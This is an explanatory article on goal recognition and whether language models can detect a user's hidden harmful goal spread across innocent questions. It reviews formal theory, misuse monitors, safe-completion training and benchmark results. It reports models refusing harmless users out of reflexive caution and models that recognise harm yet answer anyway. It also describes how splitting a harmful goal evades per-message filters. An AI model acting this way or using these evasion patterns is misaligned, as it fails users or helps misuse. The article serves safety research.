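# Can language models infer a user's hidden harmful goal? Goal recognition, theory of mind and the detection of escalating intent

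## What goal recognition is and why harmful conversations call for it

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an actor's goal from some of their actions. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on it since the 1970s, first for programs that had to follow a story or answer a question helpfully, and later for intrusion detection and household robots. It now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a person can pursue a harmful goal through a series of requests that each look harmless. A model that evaluates each request separately may help with all of them.

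In an invented conversation, a user asks a chatbot, in order, what a power of attorney allows its holder to do, how doctors tell ordinary forgetfulness from dementia, whether a bank informs the family when an elderly customer gives somebody else access to an account, and how often people with memory loss forget papers they have signed. A niece who is about to take over her aunt's affairs could ask all four questions, and so could somebody who means to empty the aunt's account. The answers are in any library, and no single question distinguishes the two people, so only the sequence could.

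### The formal problem

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, state the standard definition. A goal recognition problem has four parts, $\langle \Xi, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{O} \rangle$:

- $\Xi$, the planning domain: the actions that exist, what each one requires and what each one changes.
- $\mathcal{I}$, the initial state of the world.
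- $\mathcal{G} = \{G_1, \dots, G_n\}$, a finite set of candidate goals, one of which is the true goal.
- $\mathcal{O} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_k \rangle$, the observed actions, in order.

The observer must rank the candidate goals or give each a probability. The observed actions are in order, but there may be gaps anywhere, so someone who has seen three steps of a ten-step plan does not know whether they were the first three or the first, fifth and ninth. Plan recognition, a related problem, also involves inferring the steps the actor intends to use to reach the goal, including those still to come.

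A conversation roughly fits this definition. The user's questions are the actions. The gaps are whatever the user already knew, looked up elsewhere or did offline. The domain is general knowledge of how things get done, for example, that a power of attorney must be signed before its holder can deal with the bank. The initial state is the user's circumstances, but the model has almost no information about them beyond what the user chooses to mention.

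The candidate goals cause the most trouble because a chat, unlike a benchmark, doesn't come with a fixed list of them. Besides the niece or the thief, the user could be a novelist, a law student or a bank clerk preparing a training course. Kautz (1991) acknowledges in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* that his theory needs a closed list. It suits domains where "one can enumerate in advance all the ways of achieving a goal", and it cannot recognise a plan that its designer left out. In a conversation, an observer will never detect a harmful goal that is missing from the list. Omitting a harmless goal is just as bad, because the probabilities must sum to one, so the novelist's share goes to the remaining candidates, including the thief.

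Kautz also gives the classic small example of harmless steps that fit a harmful plan. An observer assumes that there are only four possible activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check. When someone gets a gun, the observer infers that they plan either to hunt or to rob a bank. The same person then goes to a bank, which fits either a robbery or a hunting trip plus a check to cash. Under Kautz's theory, the observer prefers the explanation with fewer separate plans, and so concludes that it is a robbery unless further information rules that out.

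This rule works very badly for judging real people, because hunters also use banks and robbers are rare. The theory can't take into account how rare robbers are. Kautz conceded that a probabilistic approach does better here, since it can treat some plans as more likely than others before seeing any evidence. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of mostly harmless users needs that ability more than almost any other observer.

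### Whether the actor ignores, helps or resists the observer

How an observer should interpret an action depends on the actor's attitude to being observed. *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) starts from the observation that people who question a computer expect it to respond to goals and plans they have not stated. Kautz credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen with two terms the field still uses, *intended* and *keyhole* recognition. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that the actor is deliberately acting to make their intentions clear. The observer cannot assume this in keyhole recognition, where the actor goes about their business as if watched through a keyhole. Later writers added *obstructed* recognition, in which the actor works against the observer.

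Ordinary chat involves intended recognition. Somebody who asks for help with a spreadsheet wants the model to understand what the spreadsheet is for. They volunteer context and correct the model when it misreads them. Their goal is open, meaning that they aren't hiding it, even if they never state it. Concealed misuse involves obstructed recognition. The user has a hidden goal, which they deliberately keep the model from inferring, and they may volunteer context for that purpose.

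Users can have harmful goals without hiding them, though. In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka study adversaries who do not know they are being watched or do not care. Some chatbot users likewise make no effort to disguise a harmful aim. Catching them demonstrates skill at keyhole recognition, but it does not show that a system can catch users who hide their goals.

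In an early paper on actors who hide their actions, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) pointed out that almost all previous work had assumed the observer sees every action. That assumption fails against a hostile actor, so their program infers the missing steps. It has a library of plans for a computer intruder, each with its steps in order, and uses two kinds of clue. The first is an action that should not have been possible yet. If the library puts two steps before a third and the observer sees only the third, the first two must have happened unobserved. The second is an effect without a visible cause, such as deleted log files, which imply that somebody deleted them.

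In their worked example, the program receives two observations, a break-in and deleted logs, and may assume up to three unseen steps. Nine complete histories fit these observations. Two fit only theft, two fit only vandalism, one fits either, and four involve the intruder pursuing two goals at once. With no other evidence, the program rates theft and vandalism as equally likely and the double goals as much less likely. Filling in the missing steps shows exactly which goals remain possible but does not identify the intruder's goal.

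Both clues have counterparts in conversation. A question can presuppose a step the user never mentioned. For example, someone who asks how to cancel a power of attorney presumably knows of one that exists. And unlike a burglar, a user who wants practical help has to reveal enough of the real task to get a usable answer. This is the main reason to think obstructed recognition is possible in chat.

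Geib and Goldman let the actor leave things out, but their approach has a weakness: it assumes that everything the observer does see is true. They acknowledge that this is doubtful in a hostile setting and suggest fixing it with a standard model of noisy observations. Such a model represents lying poorly, because a liar picks the falsehood that helps most rather than erring at random like a faulty sensor. This problem belongs to the study of deceptive planning.

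### From the cost of a plan to the probability of a goal

To judge which goals are more likely given the actions, an observer needs a number for how well each goal predicts them. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows how to calculate that number with ordinary planning software, which takes a goal and returns an efficient sequence of actions that reaches it. Ramírez and Geffner describe recognition as planning in reverse.

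For each candidate goal $G$ the observer runs the planner twice. The first run finds the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ and includes the observed actions $O$, at cost $c(G,O)$. The second finds the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ *without* complying with the observations, at cost $c(G,\bar{O})$. The difference $\Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})$ measures how far out of their way the actor has gone, if $G$ is what they want. It gives the likelihoods through

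$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar{O} \mid G)} = e^{-\beta \Delta}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly actors prefer cheap plans. Bayes' rule then combines each likelihood with a prior, the probability of the goal before any observation: $P(G \mid O) \propto P(O \mid G)\,P(G)$.

One of the paper's examples shows why the planner has to be run a second time. An actor on a grid can move up, down, left or right, each at cost 1, and the first move is up. Three goals lie ahead: one straight above the start, one up and to the left, and one up and to the right. Moving up is on a shortest path to all three, so checking only for wasted effort would not distinguish them. An actor bound for either diagonal goal could just as well have begun by moving sideways, so for those goals $\Delta = 0$ and the move up had a probability of one half. An actor bound for the goal straight above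 would have needed two extra moves to avoid starting with up, so $\Delta = -2$. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, the goal straight above gets about 47% and each of the others a little under 27%, because only the goal straight above requires a shortest path to start with that move.

The same reasoning applies to the niece and the thief. Asking what a power of attorney does serves both goals, so it gives the observer little evidence of which one the user has. A question that the thief needs answered and the niece does not gives stronger evidence. The method assumes that actors prefer plans that take less effort, but it is less clear what counts as effort in a conversation than on a grid. Asking one more question takes almost none, so a user can take detours that an actor would avoid if every step took effort.

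Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six domains, including intrusion detection, where the candidate goals, 15 on average, were different attacks on a set of servers. With only a tenth of the actions visible, the true goal was always among those the method rated most likely, with 1.8 goals tied for first place on average. With half visible, the true goal was the only one rated most likely. These are strong results, but every candidate was an attack, and all had equal priors. The test left out the possibility that the user was an administrator doing their job, and distinguishing one attack from another is much easier than distinguishing an attacker from ordinary users.

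### Bayesian inverse planning

Cognitive scientists arrived at nearly the same mathematics from the other side, by asking how people read each other. In Bayesian inverse planning the observer has a model of how a roughly rational actor would choose actions for a given goal, and uses Bayes' rule to run it backwards:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

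A "roughly" rational agent is more likely to choose better actions but may still choose worse ones, so a single odd step does not rule out a goal.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 volunteers short animations, 99 in all, of a dot moving through a maze with three marked objects. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewer rated how likely each object was to be the dot's goal. Some ratings depended on paths the dot had not taken. When a wall had a gap that led straight to one object and the dot walked around the wall anyway, viewers rated that object less likely, since a dot heading for it would have used the gap.

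Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. One assumed a single fixed goal, another let the goal change and had a parameter for how readily it did so, and a third allowed for subgoals on the way to the final goal. They also compared these with a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards. The version with changing goals predicted the volunteers' ratings best.

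The model's parameter sets how likely a goal is to change between messages, and every chat monitor has an equivalent setting, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Near zero, goals hardly ever change and the first message counts as much as the latest, so when a user begins innocently and later turns to a harmful goal, the long harmless history outweighs the recent messages. Near one, only the latest message matters, which makes the model identical to the simple rule. A filter that scores each message separately sits at this extreme, so it can't combine the evidence when a user spreads a harmful goal over many messages. People's judgments in the maze experiment fell between the two extremes.

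In a maze, anyone can compute how probable a step to the left is for an actor who wants the object on the left. There is no table of how probable a sentence is for someone with a given purpose, but a language model can take the place of one because it assigns probabilities to text.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, used this idea to build CLIPS, an assistant for household tasks and puzzles. For each goal the person might have, the program works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant, and picks a few planned actions worth mentioning. A language model then scores how likely the person's actual words would be as a request for those actions. The program multiplies the goal's weight by that score and by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as the person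 has. If someone has put three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, the assistant infers three of each. On 55 such problems, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately than GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time that received the same information and had to infer the goal directly.

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used a language model only to translate a written scene into code (where the doors are, which keys open them, what Alice picked up). A conventional inverse planner then computed the probabilities. On 18 written puzzles, this combination matched human judgements better than a language model alone did.

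Neither system transfers directly to concealed misuse. CLIPS infers goals so quickly because it assumes a cooperative speaker, whose words are a short and honest summary of their plan. This makes it a probability model of intended recognition. A user with a hidden goal chooses words that would summarize a different plan well, so an observer that assumes cooperation will grow more confident of the wrong goal with every message. To correct this, the observer would have to use the likelihood of the words given both the goal and the wish to hide it. A model trained mostly on text by people who wanted to be understood has less data for estimating that likelihood.

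### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 has a particular harmful goal, and that each question in a conversation is three times as likely to come from a user with that goal as from a user without it. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, each question multiplies the odds that the user has the goal by this ratio. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after $n$ questions they are $3^n$ to 9,999.

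| Questions | Odds, harmful to other | Probability of the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 27 : 9,999 | 0.27% |
| 6 | 729 : 9,999 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 6,561 : 9,999 | 39.6% |
| 9 | 19,683 : 9,999 | 66.3% |
| 12 | 531,441 : 9,999 | 98.2% |

Six questions in a row that all suggest a harmful goal raise its probability almost 700-fold, but only to 6.8%, so about fourteen of every fifteen users with that history are innocent. It takes nine such questions to pass 50%, and by then the user may already have what they wanted. If each question is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of ten, four are enough.

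The multiplication is only valid if the questions are independent given the goal, that is, if among users with the same goal, having asked one question makes the next neither more nor less likely. This condition does not hold in real conversations. Anyone who asks what a power of attorney is will probably ask a second question about it, whatever their purpose, so the second question adds less evidence than the first. If the first question has a ratio of 3 and each later one only 1.5, six questions bring the probability to about 0.23%, not 6.8%. Dependence can also make questions stronger evidence in combination. Getting a gun and going to the bank are both ordinary, but asking about doing them together is stronger evidence of a harmful goal than the separate ratios would suggest.

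A deeper difficulty is that users without the harmful goal are a mixed group. Most would never ask about powers of attorney, but the niece asks the same questions as the thief with the same probability. The thief is three times as likely as the group as a whole to ask each question, but no more likely than the niece. If there are twenty such nieces for every thief, again an invented number, nine questions raise the probability that the user is a thief to 4.6% instead of 66.3%, and further questions of this kind can never raise it above one in 21, or 4.8%. They only establish that the user is either a niece or a thief. To tell which, the observer needs to see a question that nieces seldom ask, or has to ask the user one of its own.

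### Inferring, judging and deciding

Even if the observer has done all this correctly and arrived at 6.8%, that estimate doesn't determine whether it should answer the next question. Inferring the goal, judging whether it is harmful, and deciding what to do about it are three separate steps.

An observer can be certain of a person's goal, as they would naturally describe it, and still misjudge whether it is harmful. The niece and the thief both want control of the aunt's bank account, and the harm depends on whether the aunt agreed and who will benefit. Similarly, in security work, a hired tester and an intruder may both want to find the flaw in a server.

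Whether the model should help depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose helping the thief is 50 times as bad as wrongly refusing an innocent user. Helping is then worse on average than refusing whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 51, about 2%, so at 6.8% the model should not simply answer. If helping the thief is only 5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, about 17%, and 6.8% is low enough to carry on helping. These numbers are invented too, but in general a model can be right to withhold help from someone who is probably innocent, or to help someone it has some reason to suspect.

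Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka rank possible explanations of behaviour by their expected cost to the observer. They argue that harmful plans are rare, so an observer who ranks explanations by probability will nearly always prefer the harmless one, while lowering the threshold to include rare plans produces many false alarms. In their example, an unusual series of computer commands fits both a common plan and a rare one. If the rare plan would take down the whole system, the observer should rank it first, however improbable it is. They build the costs into the recogniser itself to make it faster.

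With that shortcut, a high place in the ranking can mean either "likely" or "unlikely but disastrous". CLIPS first computes how probable each goal is, and only then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Keeping these steps separate is useful for a chatbot because the same bad outcome can have different causes. If the model refuses to help the niece, it may have wrongly inferred that she meant to steal. It may have inferred her goal correctly but wrongly treated relatives as people who should not hold a power of attorney. Or it may have correctly put the chance of theft at 3% but applied a threshold that was too low for the harm at stake. Better goal recognition would help only in the first case.

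## Four views of what detecting hidden intent requires

Researchers who build or test safeguards for chatbots disagree about which of these steps is the weak one. On the *capability view*, a model that understands conversations better will also detect misuse better, so general progress in AI will bring much of the improvement. On the *separate-skill view*, inferring a hidden goal is a distinct problem that needs its own tests and training. On the *follow-through view*, models often infer the intent but fail to change their reply in response. On the *output view*, a user's purpose is too uncertain to base decisions on, so safeguards should judge the help a model gives or the action it takes. Some papers support more than one of these views.

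### Detection as a by-product of understanding

Anthropic's Safeguards team argues for the capability view in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a technique in which Claude rates each conversation for possible misuse right after it replies. In the team's view, the ratings improve as the models do, because the model that had the conversation also assesses it.

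The argument assumes that spotting misuse draws on the same understanding as giving a good answer, and that this understanding grows with general capability. The first premise is plausible. To help the niece properly, a model has to work out what she is trying to do and what she will need next, and a monitor looking for a thief has to work out the same things. If both premises hold, a model that monitors itself will get better at spotting misuse as it becomes more capable. Each new model is more useful to malicious users, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a monitor that never improves will fall behind.

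*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), from the French research centre CeSIA, reaches a similar conclusion from the failures of specialised products. The title refers to the way general methods that use more computing power tend to beat specialised ones in AI research. CeSIA's researchers simply asked general-purpose models whether a prompt was harmful, and these models outperformed commercial filters built for the purpose. The blog version adds that some filters flagged anything in the format of a known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Misuse can take new forms, so a filter trained on known patterns has the same weakness as Kautz's closed list of plans.

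Neither team claims that capability alone is enough. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as one layer of defence among several, and Anthropic had to train Claude to do it. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Claude learned first from assessments written by a stronger model and then from rewards for accurate assessments. It also reports that when Anthropic removed every example of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, the model still caught those kinds of misuse almost as often, which is a good reason to think the underlying understanding is general.

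CeSIA's researchers apply their lesson only to monitoring, and warn that an accurate monitor can still fail against a determined attacker. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to their benchmark, complicates the lesson. It found that the best specialised filters now match the best general models on plainly harmful requests, although general models still do better on jailbreaks. Within a family of models, the more capable ones did not detect more misuse, though newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms. Understanding may matter more when a user spreads a goal over many innocent-looking messages, but tests that use clear-cut single prompts can't show whether it does.

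### A skill of its own

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *ObjexMT*, distinguish recognising harmful content from inferring what somebody wants. A model can label a conversation harmful from its words alone, without knowing the user's goal. When the user disguises the goal, those words may be missing, and the model has to infer it from a long and sometimes contradictory exchange. Skill at recognising harmful content is therefore weak evidence of skill at inferring goals. They conclude that a test should ask the model for the user's goal and compare its answer with the true one. They also want to test calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, because anyone who acts on the inference needs to know when to distrust it.

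They advise telling the model the objective where feasible, and otherwise relying on its inference only when it is confident. This suits models that grade conversations for researchers, who often know the objective, but in a live chat only the user who is hiding the objective knows it.

Nor does skill with open goals guarantee skill with hidden ones, as CLIPS's reliance on cooperative speakers shows.

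*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) argues that models need special training to detect hidden intent. Existing defences are trained on harmful conversations paired with safe replies. According to the paper, they mostly learn what such conversations look like, and so they also refuse harmless users who raise sensitive topics. Making the model reason first doesn't help if it settles on one interpretation early and then uses its reasoning to justify it. Miah and colleagues adapt a method for intelligence analysts, training the model to make the strongest case for both a harmless purpose and a harmful one before it answers. For the niece and the thief, this would direct the model to look for questions that only one of them would ask.

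Miah and colleagues trained a single small model, so they don't show whether a much larger one would learn the skill without special training. Kim and colleagues go further and suggest that their results point to limits of current architectures, but they tested models from 2025.

### Inference without follow-through

A model can hold information that never affects what it writes. Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from the model's internal activity. Using probes, Kwon (2026) found in *They Infer What You Meant* that models register whether someone who shares a finished project wants recognition or criticism, and that some offer criticism either way. If apparent failures to notice harmful goals have the same cause, better inference won't prevent them. Developers would instead have to make sure the inference changes the reply.

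Kwon studied only harmless intents, and says that the gap varies between models and is not a scaling law. Other work reports a similar gap for harmful requests. In *SafeDepth* (2026), harmful intent was readable partway through the model's processing, but later steps sometimes still led to a harmful answer. The gap also appears without probes. CeSIA's researchers found that general-purpose models often answered questions they had classified as harmful.

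*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see and hear from the user's point of view, separates this failure from a failure to understand. It sorts replies to harmful requests into four groups:

| | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Model understood the harm** | Ideal guard | Alignment gap |
| **Model did not understand the harm** | Reflexive refusal | Comprehension gap |

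The follow-through view is about the alignment gap, where a model understands that a request is harmful but still gives an unsafe answer. In tests with audio input, this was the main failure of Google's Gemini, whereas open-source models often gave unsafe answers without understanding the harm. The view therefore fits some models much better than others. Another model, Muse Spark, often refused without understanding why the request was harmful, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model inferred the harm.

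Most of this evidence comes from single requests. If a goal emerges only over ten messages, the model might never represent it internally, and would then have no detected intent to act on.

### Judging the help instead of the purpose

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, make OpenAI's case for the output view. Many requests are *dual-use*, with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the wording often doesn't show which one the user intends. A model trained either to help fully or to refuse must guess, and its guess depends on the phrasing. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, received two requests for the same technical figures about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. It refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full, although the figures were equally dangerous. Yuan and colleagues conclude that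 training should focus on whether the output is safe.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, make a similar argument about AI agents, which act through tools such as email and web browsers. A malicious message does no harm until the agent carries it out, so they want monitors to judge what the agent does. Such a monitor works the same way whether a user has split up a harmful task or an outsider has planted an instruction in a web page. They define a useful alarm as one raised after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it has carried out the overall goal.

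This argument is stronger for agents than for chat. An email that tricks people into giving up their passwords looks harmful whoever ordered it. In a chat the only action is the reply, and an explanation of how a power of attorney works is the same text whether the niece or the thief asked for it.

### How safe completions work

OpenAI's method has two training stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the written policy for that kind of content, then produces its reasoning and an answer. Another model filters out the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining answers and their reasoning from the prompt alone. It learns to answer directly, to give a *safe completion*, which is a general answer that leaves out operational detail, or to refuse with a reason and suggest alternatives.

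The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and learns from a score for each. Reply $i$ gets a safety score $s_i$ and a helpfulness score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A reply can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose, with invented scores, that a fully detailed answer to a dual-use request gets 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a bare refusal gets 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Both receive a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety receives 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of reply instead of the other two.

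The safety score depends on a policy that OpenAI rewrote for this purpose. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, the test was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for it. The test is now whether the reply would amount to *meaningful facilitation*, meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a model may describe commonly known methods of car theft in broad terms, but may not give targeted or actionable help. Intent still counts when the user reveals it, so if someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

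Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. It was also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two differ in many other ways.

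The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparisons, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy found the model trained to give safe completions more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated the two about equally safe.

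These results support the output view for dangerous information, where leaving out the detail removes most of the danger. They are weaker evidence for it when somebody pursues a harmful goal through harmless questions. Both the reward and the evaluation score one reply at a time, so every answer the thief receives could get full marks for safety even if the answers together help with the theft.

Researchers can also adopt the idea of constructive answers and still decide whom to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, but tries to make the refusals more informative.

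### Where the views are compatible

The capability and separate-skill views are closer than they appear, because training may turn general understanding into reliable reporting of misuse. Anthropic's method combines the two. The remaining dispute is about how much of the training must deal specifically with concealment.

The capability and follow-through views are also compatible. A model that understands a harmful request and answers it anyway can still be a good monitor, because another system or a human reviewer can act on its judgement. CeSIA's researchers hold both views for this reason. They found that models are better at recognising harmful questions than at refusing them, and they recommend using models as monitors. Self-assessment also makes use of this gap between recognition and refusal, since it comes after the reply and doesn't depend on whether Claude refused.

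The output view also requires inference. To judge whether a reply materially lowers the barrier to harm, a model must have some idea of what people might do with it, and over a long conversation it must remember what it has already provided. But it does not have to decide which kind of user is asking. Yuan and colleagues report that their method suits stronger models especially well, as one would expect on the capability view.

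### Five questions on which the views differ

Many of the predictions are inferred from the papers' arguments, because none of the papers takes a position on all five questions below.

| Question | Capability view | Separate-skill view | Follow-through view | Output view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do models infer open goals well? | Yes, and better with each generation | Possibly, but this says little about hidden goals | Yes, often better than their replies suggest | Often, but not well enough to decide whom to help |
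| Does the skill carry over to hidden goals? | Largely | Poorly, without special training | More than replies suggest, because some apparent misses are unused inferences | Unreliably, because different users can send the same messages |
| Do models act on what they infer? | More often as they improve | Yes, if training ties the reply to the inference | Often not | This matters less if the reply is safe for any user |
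| Does the evidence arrive in time? | Sooner for more capable models | Sooner for models trained to follow the whole conversation | Sometimes, but the reply doesn't reflect it | Often too late for purpose, but each reply or action can be judged as it comes |
| Does general capability suffice? | For most of the task | No | No, because the inference must also change the reply | No, because some of the evidence doesn't exist |

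A model's success at inferring goals that users don't hide would do little to show which view is right. Failure would be strong evidence against the capability view, because a model that misreads people who want to be understood is unlikely to recognize the goals of people who are hiding them.

Carry-over is a better test if researchers compare the same models on open and hidden versions of similar goals. If the accuracy gap between the versions shrinks as models improve, without training on concealment, that supports the capability view. If the gap stays the same while accuracy on open goals rises, that supports the separate-skill view. A wrong answer on the hidden version is ambiguous, though, because the model may have missed the goal or may have represented it internally and failed to report it, as the follow-through view predicts.

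Under the output view, a model can act sooner because it does not have to wait for enough evidence about the user. But when the harm comes from a combination of replies, the model has already given most of the help by the time the combination is recognisable.

The last question depends partly on the available evidence. When the niece and the thief ask the same questions, a more capable model does better only if the conversation contains a difference that weaker models miss, or if it can ask a question that reveals one.

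## How well language models infer goals that nobody is hiding

Researchers have used planning puzzles, everyday requests and recordings of people going about their day to test how well language models infer goals that nobody is hiding. The puzzles are the most artificial of these tests but the easiest to interpret, because every puzzle has a known answer and the experimenter controls how much of the plan the model sees.

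### Planning puzzles

Gusmão and colleagues took their puzzles from four standard domains of planning research. In Blocks World, a hand stacks lettered blocks, and each candidate goal is a different stack. Each puzzle has about 20 candidates, and a full plan takes 14 or 15 actions. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, with seven candidates and plans of about 22 actions. Dock-Worker Robots, the hardest domain, also has about seven candidates, but its plans average 52 actions and involve many objects that depend on each other. Campus has only two candidates and about five actions, so it tests for minimum competence.

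Each model received the rules of the domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions in the plan. In Blocks World, 10% of a plan is one or two actions. The model had to give every candidate a probability, name the most probable goal, or all of them if several tied, and then explain its reasoning. The prompt included no worked examples.

For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues ran a conventional program based on *landmarks*. A landmark of a goal is an action that anyone pursuing it must take at some point, whatever route they choose. The program works out the landmarks of each candidate in advance, and then scores each goal by the share of them it has observed:

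$$\text{score}(G, \mathcal{O}) = \frac{\text{number of landmarks of } G \text{ among the observed actions}}{\text{total number of landmarks of } G}$$

Suppose the candidate goals are making tea and making instant coffee. Tea requires filling the kettle, boiling it, taking out a teabag and pouring the water. Coffee requires the same actions, except with opening the coffee jar instead of taking out a teabag. After someone fills the kettle, both goals score 1/4. If they then open the jar, coffee scores 2/4 and tea stays at 1/4, so the program names coffee.

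The table gives results over all four domains, in per cent except for the number of goals named.

| | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10% of actions observed | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| Accuracy, 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| Accuracy, 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| Accuracy, 70% | 87.4 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Accuracy, 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 |
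| Goals named, 10% | 1.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Goals named, 100% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Precision, 10% | 39.4 | 27.6 | 14.9 | 16.4 |
| Precision, 100% | 89.1 | 94.2 | 66.3 | 32.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B is a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. GPT-5.4 was the company's frontier model at the time, and GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model.

An answer counts as accurate if the true goal is among those the model names, so a model that named every candidate every time would score 100%. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report the *spread*, which is the average number of goals named, and the *precision*, which is the chance, averaged over puzzles, that a goal picked at random from those the model named is the true one.

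High accuracy can be misleading. On Campus, GPT-4o scored 100% with only 10% of the actions visible, but it named an average of 1.9 of the two candidates. Its precision was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Similarly, with 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS was more accurate than the landmark program but not more precise. With the whole plan visible, GPT-OSS was the more precise of the two, so its high accuracy at that point doesn't just come from naming more candidates.

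The number of goals named also explains why GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by ten points when it saw 30% of the actions instead of 10%. With more evidence, it named fewer than half as many goals. Its precision rose from 14.9% to 22.4%, so the extra evidence hadn't made it worse at the task.

### Knowing the domain and using the evidence

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ less in what they know about a domain than in how well they combine a growing number of observations. An observer that relied only on background knowledge would do about as well with a tenth of the plan as with all of it. GPT-4o comes close to this pattern, matching the landmark program at 10% of the plan but falling far behind it as more is shown. Ignorance of the domain is unlikely to explain this, since the prompt contained the rules and Blocks World is common in the text that models learn from.

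The models' written explanations support this conclusion. In one puzzle, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal included the block that had just been put down, although several did. In another, it identified facts that distinguished the candidates but gave them all the same score. GPT-OSS usually worked out the state that the observed actions would produce, then counted how many of each goal's facts were true in that state. GPT-5.4 sometimes identified an action that shouldn't have been possible yet and inferred the missing steps, which is the first of Geib and Goldman's clues. But it could also make mistakes on long sequences, and once worked out a ten-block stack that was entirely wrong even though every action was visible.

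GPT-4o did make some use of the evidence, though its accuracy stayed flat. In Blocks World, it named an average of 5.3 of about 20 possible goals after seeing 10% of the actions, and 2.0 after seeing all of them. Its list included the true goal 43.5% of the time in the first case and 41.3% in the second. Random lists of the same lengths would include it about 26% and 10% of the time, so GPT-4o's margin over chance grew from 17 to 31 percentage points, a much smaller improvement than GPT-OSS achieved.

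A more serious problem for the comparison is that the models did different amounts of reasoning before they answered. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, which was meant to keep the written reasoning from influencing the scores. But GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it begins its answer. It produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle, depending on how many actions it saw, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. Since each answer had to score every candidate and explain the choice, GPT-5.4 can have done little reasoning beforehand. The required order therefore restricted GPT-5.4 much more than GPT-OSS.

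This makes it hard to conclude that the small model is better at goal recognition than the large one. The small model more likely did well because it had room to trace the actions step by step. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether the other models would improve if they could reason first. Running GPT-5.4 on the same puzzles with short and long reasoning would show whether reasoning length makes the difference.

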